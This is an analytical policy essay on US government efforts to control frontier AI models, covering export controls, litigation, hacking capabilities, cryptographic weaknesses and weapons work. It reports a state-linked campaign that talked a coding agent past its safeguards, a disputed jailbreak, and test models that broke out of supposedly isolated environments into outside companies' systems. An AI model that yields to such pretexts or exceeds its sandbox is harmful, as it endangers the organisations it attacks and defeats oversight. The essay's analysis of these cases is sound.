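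Commerce could answer that access leaks the technology, because a developer can put a huge number of questions to a strong model and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it to Claude. The Harvard essay counters that the rules exempt object code, even though people can also reverse-engineer it with enough labour.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers the government a better argument. Export law covers "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable wrote a working exploit for a user abroad, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and it would clearly have left the country. Commerce could then regulate dangerous answers without claiming that harmless ones export the model. But Lutnick's letter named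 the two models without specifying any kind of output. On Rozenshtein's theory, a ban that broad is justified only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop the dangerous answers.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal basis at least plausible on its face, although he filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its separate case against the Pentagon. The Harvard essay calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

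### The disputed jailbreak

David Sacks gave the government's version of events, which Rozenshtein relays. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards serious enough to make the model usable as a cyber weapon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export control as a last resort when it refused.

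According to Anthropic, officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

The government had reason to worry, because only safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, and anyone who could reliably defeat them would have an unrestricted hacking model. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses such risks. But by Anthropic's account, CAISI had rated even Fable's original safeguards highly. A jailbreak of Fable also does little to explain the ban on Mythos 5, which vetted organisations were already using with its cyber safeguards off. The R Street Institute notes that Commerce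 put no similar controls on GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it. Commerce may have been right about the danger, but it published neither its evidence nor a standard that other developers could test their models against.

### From a ban to a list of approved users

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Reddie quotes him as having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter lifted the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not exempt Fable, which Anthropic brought back on 1 July.

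For a few days, a chosen group could use the model without its cyber safeguards, while the public could not use even the version that had them. The first letter had led to a shutdown for everybody, which gave no outside organisation an advantage over another. Access became exclusive when Commerce began granting exemptions, because it could then choose who had the model.

Parts of the NSA also lost Mythos 5 in June because of the shutdown, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, which relies on two unnamed people. The cause was the export control, which was meant to keep the model from foreign intelligence services, and not the court dispute then under way between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Economist's defence editor, citing an unnamed official, wrote that the agency's red teams had been using Mythos to test internal networks and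 lost it because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. One of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still have earlier versions under older arrangements.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The court case grew out of a contract negotiation, which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. By January 2026 its terms of use were looser than the public ones and permitted offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

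On 24 February Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implies the company is a danger to national security, while the second implies it is essential to national security.

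Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits. It could not see the military's prompts or the risk score that Claude Gov recorded for each one, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the department had installed it. If the military had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the press or an insider.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth designated it a risk under two laws. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, and according to the R Street Institute nobody had applied the label to an American company before. Anthropic told the court that reinstating the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and the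 government did not rebut the figure.

Two courts reached opposite results, partly because the two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 of the military procurement code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. It allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if no milder measure is reasonably available, but gives him no power over other agencies or over contractors' unrelated business.

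On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, and its lawyers had by then backed away from the memo's claim that Anthropic could access models already in use. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal, even though the government was treating it as a suspected saboteur. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also stressed that the department could still buy its AI from another supplier.

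The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this act by two votes to one, and held that the supplier's motive does not matter. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

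The two rulings' interpretations of the statutes are compatible, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Their findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, since both courts were judging the same few weeks of events.

The government's strongest argument concerns its dependence on the supplier. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation, although Dario Amodei,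 the chief executive, later told the department that the company had no objection. The appeals court's majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The department could have removed that danger by changing supplier. A designation also stops contractors from bringing the product into covered systems. The scope of this one was disputed. Hegseth had announced a ban on all business with Anthropic, but Justice Department lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the department. Under section 3252 they could even use it as a tool to write software for a military system, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain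 Risk “Designation”*.

Judge Karen Henderson warned in her September dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The Pentagon signed its eight classified-network agreements, which include the lawful-use standard, two months after it designated Anthropic. Some of those companies might have accepted the standard anyway, but they negotiated knowing what had happened to a company that refused.

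On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force, and judges may be reluctant to disturb it during a war. The same court refused to suspend it in April, weighing the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military gets AI in an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

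### Pressure without a published order

A designation produces a document that a court can review, but an official's private request may not. Most of what outsiders know about such requests comes from reporters' anonymous sources.

In April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was in talks to use Mythos Preview across the government while still trying to blacklist Anthropic. Evidence in Lin's case later confirmed that Amodei and senior officials had discussed working together on the model. The White House reportedly also opposed letting more organisations use it. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, after weeks of work with government and industry partners, according to Defense One, so any opposition had either faded or Anthropic went ahead despite it.

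VandeHei (2026) made a much larger claim on 6 December in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reporting that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause this work. He does not know whether all three did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results.

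VandeHei identifies no source for any of this, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that The Next Web had not verified it. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced the day before that their researchers had found weaknesses in some encryption, but the request to pause and the rejected models have not been publicly confirmed. VandeHei does not name the models, which could include Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

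On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial contradicts VandeHei's account of the agency, but it does not settle whether anyone asked for a pause, because VandeHei attributed that request to the administration as a whole.

If VandeHei is right, companies have been accepting something close to the mandatory licence that the June order says it does not create. A company could legally ignore an informal refusal, but after June it would know what BIS might do next. The encryption request is more complicated. If every company stopped, none would gain the capability, and VandeHei thinks the officials and companies behaved sensibly. But the NSA would keep whatever the companies had already told it, and the reported request would not stop the agency's own mathematicians from continuing.

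### Powers the government has not used

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and to fill them first. To control a product's general distribution in the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market.

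An order to deliver Claude would fit the law fairly well. A demand for Claude without Anthropic's usual terms would be more doubtful, because the Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject orders from buyers who won't accept its regular terms of sale. An order to train a new, more compliant model would be even more doubtful, because the rules also normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply.

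The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions, covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury already uses it to ban the provision of some cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard essay, the act is an even weaker basis for restricting Fable than export law, because Congress has barred the president from using it to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

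To nationalise an AI company, a president would need authority from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. The Supreme Court set that test in 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, after President Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. Congress could supply the authority, but the Fifth Amendment would then oblige the government to pay the owners just compensation. The test gives companies limited protection. Anthropic invoked it against Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude, but Lin rejected that claim because the company had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the authority.

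### When restriction gives the state an advantage

A state gains exclusive access only if it can use a model that others cannot. The supply-chain designation did nearly the opposite, because banks and foreign companies could still buy Claude while the military prepared to remove it from its systems within 180 days. The Pentagon may instead have gained more compliant suppliers. The Defense Production Act would secure the government's supply, but everyone else could keep buying the same model unless the president also restricted civilian sales.

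Of these measures, export control comes closest to giving the government exclusive access, but in June it didn't work as intended because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. That may change. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet the customers who use their least restricted models, and a company that knows every user's nationality could obey a similar order within hours without disconnecting any American agency. Identity checks are a sensible precaution against criminals, but they would also make it much easier for the government to issue another such order.

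## What restricted AI adds to hacking and codebreaking

In June 2026, Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed over whether a jailbroken Fable 5 could do anything that other public models could not. Exclusive government access raises a similar question, because an agency gains from a restricted model only if it lets the agency's hackers do more than they already can with public models.

### The steps of a state hacking operation

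Suppose an intelligence service wants to read a foreign ministry's email. Its hackers first need a way in. They may look for an unknown flaw in the ministry's software and then write an exploit for it. Writing the exploit is often harder than finding the flaw, because many flaws only crash a program without giving an attacker control of it. The hackers may not have to do either if the ministry has left an old flaw unpatched or kept a default password.

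Hackers who break into a ministry's network usually start with access to one unimportant machine, so they have to move through the network to the mail server, collecting passwords and permissions on the way. They also have to stay hidden, often for months, because a ministry that notices them will shut them out and become careful about what it writes. Then someone has to read what they took, which may be millions of messages, some of them encrypted.

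There is good published evidence on AI's ability to write exploits and move through networks. The evidence on its ability to find flaws is disputed, and the evidence on its ability to stay hidden is poor. There is very little evidence on its ability to read encrypted material, apart from the weaknesses that two companies announced in December 2026, and the details of those are secret.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

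The best-documented real operation used a model that anyone could rent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, describe it in *Sovereign by necessity?* In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent for an espionage campaign. It disclosed the case in November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had built software that gave the agent one task after another, and they got the model to cooperate by passing the work off as defensive security testing.

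The campaign had about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It scouted the targets, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote up its own activity. Humans stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

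The 80 to 90% is a share of the labour, so it doesn't measure how much AI improved the hackers' results. Outside analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source, and thought the novelty was in the coordination and volume. The model's output also included overstated findings and some invented results, so people had to check it. A service that already employs good hackers would mainly have gained the ability to try thirty targets with the staff it once needed for a few.

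The campaign is mostly useful as a baseline for judging what exclusive access adds. The attackers got this far with a commercial product after talking their way past its safeguards, without an unrestricted version or an early preview. A restricted model therefore has to be compared with what hackers can do using commercial AI, not with what they can do without AI.

### Results from controlled tests

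In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on how far the best public models could get through a realistic simulated attack on a company. Over eighteen months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its counterpart at the start of that period. A full attempt cost about £65, so a thousand would cost £65,000, perhaps a year's pay for one experienced security tester.

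No public model finished the attack. The models performed much worse when they had to reverse-engineer software (work out how a program functions without its source code) or manage several processes at once. The agency also noted that their attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

By July the strongest models were completing a comparable exercise in more than half of their attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, that also tested the leading closed American models, presumably including Mythos 5. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest of them completed the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. The Chinese model, whose weights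 are public, completed it once.

The institutes' other test, ExploitBench, covers only writing exploits. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets in turning each into an attack. The most capable closed models achieved the worst outcome for the victim, in which the attacker can run any code on the machine, on an average of 20 of the 41. Since other people had already found the flaws, the result doesn't measure how well the models search for new ones.

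In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. These findings fit AISLE's experiment, in which openly available models detected flaws well once they had a head start.

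An AI that is better at writing exploits is useful to a state even if it finds no new flaws. Software makers constantly publish patches, each patch shows attackers where the old flaw was, and many organisations take weeks or months to install it. An agency that can turn a published flaw into a working exploit in hours can attack those organisations before they install the patch, without needing any zero-days.

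OpenAI's risk ratings rose over the same period. In December 2025 it warned that its coming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Such models might develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or assist with complex intrusions into companies and industrial plants, according to Reuters' *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose “high” cybersecurity risk* (2025). On 1 September 2026 the company said that its Astra model had reached the next level, "critical", and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help. A company rating its own product before a stock market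 listing has reasons both to exaggerate the risk and to play it down, so the rating is weaker evidence than the institutes' tests.

### How far the tests carry over to real targets

The British and American institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the most they could do. The scores therefore overstate what an ordinary customer gets, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. But a state with exclusive access may have the same version the institutes tested, in which case the scores apply to it directly. The gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded model is then a large part of that state's advantage. The advantage is smaller against rivals who can bypass a public model's safeguards, as the operators of the 2025 campaign did.

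The use of a simulated network is a more serious limit. Its designers made sure that a path to the end exists, while a real ministry's network may have no such path, or none that an attacker can reach in time. The 32-step network was also weakly defended. On a real network, somebody may notice failed logins and disconnect the machine, so a model that reached step 28 in the test might have been caught at step five. Early detection is a bigger problem for spies than for criminals, who can profit from a conspicuous attack that lasts an afternoon.

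These models have faced real defenders by accident, during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its most capable models, running with reduced safeguards in what it thought was an isolated test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems that run Hugging Face's business. They took more than 17,000 actions, and Hugging Face said that no human attacker could have carried out an attack on that scale, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Anthropic later said that one of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during a test, and Meta reported something similar.

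Woodward and Rogoyski object to press accounts of models "going rogue", because people had disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are right about who was to blame, but that doesn't change what the models were able to do. The incident also fits poorly with their conclusion that AI exploits existing gaps and does not yet create access where basic security is sound. That was true of the deliberate campaigns they reviewed, which relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, but at Hugging Face the models used a previously unknown flaw. Still, seventeen thousand actions is far from stealthy, and no published test shows a model remaining undetected in a defended network for months.

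An agency like the NSA could already get into difficult targets, so the documented gain is mostly that it can develop more exploits, faster, and use them against more networks at once. A service with few skilled hackers would gain more, because the model would supply skills the service lacks.

### The weaknesses in today's cryptography

Spies have often bypassed encryption by stealing keys or reading messages on a phone before it encrypts them, because the mathematics was too hard to attack. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be recording. They do this with a calculation that is easy to perform but, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow to reverse. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to reverse it. Cryptographers trust such systems because many clever people have tried and failed to break them.

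On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) reporting that researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in encryption methods that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies said they had promptly reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are publishing neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

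The public had learned three days earlier that something was wrong. On 2 December the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. These newer algorithms are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. In a press release quoted by the cryptographer Schneier (2026) in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA wrote that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" when Paoletto interviewed him for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost a good deal of its value.

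That same day the NSA also joined two other agencies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests how both descriptions could be accurate. The attack may be barely practical, slow to run and affordable for only a few organisations, so the threat could be immediate without being widespread. Such an attack would favour rich states even if everyone knew the method, because few others could afford the computers.

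### Which systems are affected

The agencies have not named an algorithm, so outsiders have had to infer it from the NSA's technical guidance. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at the list of methods the agency told operators to search for in their systems. It covers all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so it includes P-256 and the Curve25519 family, the 256-bit curves that secure many ordinary connections. RSA, which is also widely used in web encryption, is not on the list. Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now accepts a hybrid of an old curve and a new algorithm, against all its earlier advice, apparently because the hybrid is the quickest to install. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

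Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure that the same list pointed to a new attack. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so he would expect the same choices with or without one. He suspects that the agency expects surprises from AI mathematics in general and knows how slowly governments replace equipment.

Hurst's objection weakens the inference from the list, but it doesn't explain why the NSA changed its mind about hybrids. Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though an anonymous source could be repeating everyone else's guess. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. Soghoian reports that Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National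 Cyber Security Centre, would not even tell Martin and other journalists whether the threat involves quantum computers. Most likely, someone has weakened the 256-bit curves by an unknown amount.

How much a new method reduces the work matters, because cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet read a message. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A method that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take 268 million times less work, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. Yet a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key. If the method needed 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. The public doesn't know which of these cases, if either, resembles the real one.

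### Anthropic's lattice papers are a separate matter

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published AI-made results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, including a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Whitehouse said that the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark", and the two companies confirmed that it is unrelated to the lattice papers. His agency told organisations to keep their existing timetables, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

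People who confuse the two will do the opposite of what the agencies advise. If they believe the secret weakness is in lattice systems, they will put off adopting them and stay longer on the older ones, which actually have the weakness.

A better reason to hesitate is that cryptographers have studied the post-quantum algorithms for a much shorter time than the older ones, which could make them easier for AI to break. This is why the NSA's advice surprised Schneier. The lattice papers somewhat reassure Valsorda because they suggest that the AI companies have looked hard at the new standards and found nothing practical. That reassurance depends on the companies publishing what they find, and they have just declined to do so for the older systems. But they did say explicitly that the secret findings don't affect the new standards, and NIST, which sets those standards, says it remains confident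 in them.

### Repairing a flaw or keeping it

Suppose the NSA finds a zero-day in Windows that affects the computers of both foreign generals and American hospitals. If the agency tells Microsoft, the company can fix the flaw for both. If it keeps quiet, it can read the generals' files, but the hospitals remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw.

The United States decides whether to disclose or keep a newly discovered security flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it with a recommendation. Other agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object, and a board with members from intelligence, police and civilian departments settles disagreements, by vote if necessary. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much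 damage they could do with it, and how valuable the flaw is for espionage or policing. It reviews the flaws it keeps every year.

The NSA runs the board's secretariat. The charter allows agreements with foreign or private partners to limit disclosure, so the unpublished confidentiality terms of an AI access agreement could affect whether an agency discloses a flaw it finds with a company's model. Soghoian describes the process as a tilted scale for weighing secrecy against safety. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the government's first public report, for 2023, gave the number of flaws disclosed (39) but not the number kept secret.

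EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files between computers, is the standard example of what can go wrong. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to disable more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The NotPetya attack also used it in June, and the White House later put the damage from that attack at about $10 billion.

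When WannaCry struck, a repair had been available for two months, but many organisations had not installed it. Critics of secrecy usually stress the theft of the exploit rather than this delay. After a state reports a flaw, the maker has to write a repair and every user has to apply it, and both steps are slow.

### A thousand flaws at once

The equities process handles flaws one by one, which is sensible when they are scarce. A restricted model could make them plentiful, which would change the choice an agency faces. As an invented example, suppose an agency finds 1,000 serious flaws in common software during a month of exclusive access, and the software's maintainers can repair 50 a month. Six months later, a rival service gets an equally good model and finds half of the flaws that are still open.

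| What the agency does | Repaired after six months | Still open | Found by the rival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeps all 1,000 secret | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reports all, with 50 repairs a month | 300 | 700 | 350 |
| Reports all, with 150 repairs a month | 900 | 100 | 50 |

If the agency reports every flaw it finds, it denies the rival 150 flaws when 50 are repaired a month, and 450 when 150 are repaired a month. Giving up its secrets therefore improves public safety more when repairs are faster.

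Because repairs are slow, a spy agency also loses little by reporting the flaws it finds. If the agency had found only ten, the maintainers would have fixed them all within the month. With a thousand, the average flaw stays open for ten and a half months and the last batch for twenty, so the agency could report them all and still have hundreds to use, unless a rule forbade it. The NSA helps run the clearinghouse that Trump's June order created to coordinate repairs. Depending on the clearinghouse's rules, the agency might be able to see every unfixed flaw that others have reported.

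Holding back just a few flaws, as officials may be tempted to do, would still put the public at risk. Suppose the agency reports 980 flaws and keeps the twenty most useful. Maintainers who knew about those twenty would have repaired them in the first month. Instead, the rival, which finds half of all the flaws, would have ten of them by month six. The agency can argue that withholding them does the public no harm for the first nineteen months, since maintainers repair 50 flaws a month either way, but those repairs would leave out the most useful flaws.

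A board could not seriously weigh a thousand flaws one by one, because even ten minutes on each would take more than four working weeks. It would have to decide by category and leave the rest to a default rule, which would then matter more than the board's judgment. Most flaws would be reported if agencies had to report every one that nobody specifically argued for keeping, but most would stay secret for a long time if agencies could keep each flaw until the board reached it.

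Exclusive access also affects how fast flaws are repaired. Maintainers who have the same model can check reports and write repairs faster than those working by hand, so withholding it from them slows repairs, which weakens the case for reporting flaws. Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, is already telling organisations to prepare for a flood of repairs to decades of neglected problems, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. That advice helps organisations install repairs but doesn't help maintainers write them.

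### Why a cryptographic weakness changes the choice again

A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics cannot be patched, so every browser, bank card reader and satellite that uses the algorithm needs a different one, and some hardware cannot accept a replacement. Hurst gives a discouraging precedent. The US government gave its agencies until December 2009 to add digital signatures to their internet address records, and nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal sites without them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to different algorithms in the first half of 2027. Britain's cyber agency, which knows of the discovery, still gives operators of critical systems until the start of 2031 to make their most important changes.

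The British timetable is only mild evidence that the attack is expensive, because the agency belongs to an intelligence service that might benefit from a slow move.

A codebreaking agency also loses less from disclosure than a hacking unit would. The NSA wrote that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and large intelligence services can all do this. Changing the algorithm in 2027 does not protect a conversation recorded in 2024. A state that knows how to break the encryption can thus warn everybody today and still read old traffic, along with new traffic from anyone slow to switch. It would keep less of its advantage with digital signatures, which prove that a message or program comes from the right sender. An attacker exploits these by impersonating a server or signing a fake software update, which works only on systems that still trust the old algorithm.

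The US government has taken a middle course between repair and secrecy by warning people without telling them what is wrong. This is defensible, since publishing the method would help attackers at once and defenders only years later. But it leaves an engineer who can fund only one plan unable to tell whether to follow Valsorda and get rid of 256-bit curves first, or follow the longer official timetable.

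It is also unclear how long the government waited. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's cryptography work had been on hold since October, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). If Anthropic stopped because of what it found, at least a month passed between the discovery and the warning. Some of that time would have gone into checking the result and preparing advice.

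Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew before the companies did. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and historians cannot document in detail any American codebreaking success since the Second World War. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but his agency had heard about it from the NSA, so his remark is weak evidence of what the NSA already knew. The NSA's earlier preference for P-384 is equally consistent with prior knowledge of a weakness in the smaller curves and with ordinary caution.

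In this case two companies chose to report their findings, and a public warning followed. The NSA is now considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding from AI codebreaking research, according to the same Reuters report. Under the 2017 charter, the NSA already receives reports of flaws in cryptography it has certified or approved, and must then submit those flaws to the equities process. With both rules in place, the NSA, which gains most from a secret weakness, would learn of it first and be responsible for telling the other agencies.

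## What restricted AI could add to weapons development

An intelligence agency can use an exploit the same day it finishes writing it. After designing a missile, a state still has to obtain the materials, build the missile, test-fire it, fix whatever failed, build a few hundred more and train soldiers to use them. A model that is superhuman at design should therefore add less to a missile programme than to a hacking unit. How much less depends on how the programme's time is divided between design and these later steps.

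### From idea to trained unit

Programmes differ and their stages overlap, but most new weapons pass through seven.

| Stage | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Studying an enemy's weapons and comparing many ideas | Commanders and legislators have to agree on what they want and pay for it |
| Design | Proposing layouts, materials and software, and checking them against requirements | Laboratory work on new materials |
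| Simulation | Approximating slow calculations and running thousands of variants | Getting real measurements to check the results against |
| Prototype | Planning the manufacture and instructing the machines | Making parts, and waiting for those that few suppliers sell |
| Testing | Choosing the most informative tests and analysing the results | Flights, firings and the ageing of materials |
| Production | Scheduling, inspection and fault-finding | Building factories, hiring skilled workers, buying components |
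| Training of forces | Simulators, tutoring and manuals | People learn at human speed, and units have to practise together |

The concept, design and simulation stages of a weapons programme are mostly thinking and calculating, and whoever holds a model can do more of both by running more copies. From the prototype stage onwards, the programme also needs materials, test ranges and people.

### What military laboratories have done so far

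Much of the public evidence comes from the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which have relied heavily on simulation since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. Full simulations are slow, so the laboratories train surrogate models, AI systems that learn from past results and give approximate answers almost at once. The Department of Energy's *AI* describes them as "dramatically speeding up" work on the existing stockpile. A team at one of the laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, trained such a model on tens of thousands of simulated fusion experiments. Its predictions change instantly when a designer alters the input, according to R&D World.

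Livermore and Los Alamos told a summit in early 2026 that they had made warhead design calculations 20 times faster, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against new warhead production. It is unclear how much of the speedup came from AI rather than newer supercomputers. Speakers at the same summit called the workforce their greatest barrier, so the whole job had evidently not sped up by as much as the calculations.

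Los Alamos also runs OpenAI models on a classified supercomputer, partly for research on how plutonium ages, according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*. This is the clearest public case of a commercial developer's models being used in nuclear weapons research, but outsiders can't easily tell what the models have contributed.

More is known about Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone that the laboratories built as a flight test vehicle. Engineers used AI to lay out the inside and improve how the vehicle copes with heat and stress, then printed the body in seven pieces at once (Sandia National Laboratories, *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*). This saved a good deal of time and money. They designed, built and tested it between October 2025 and March 2026, and in May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet, as Aerospace Testing International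 reported.

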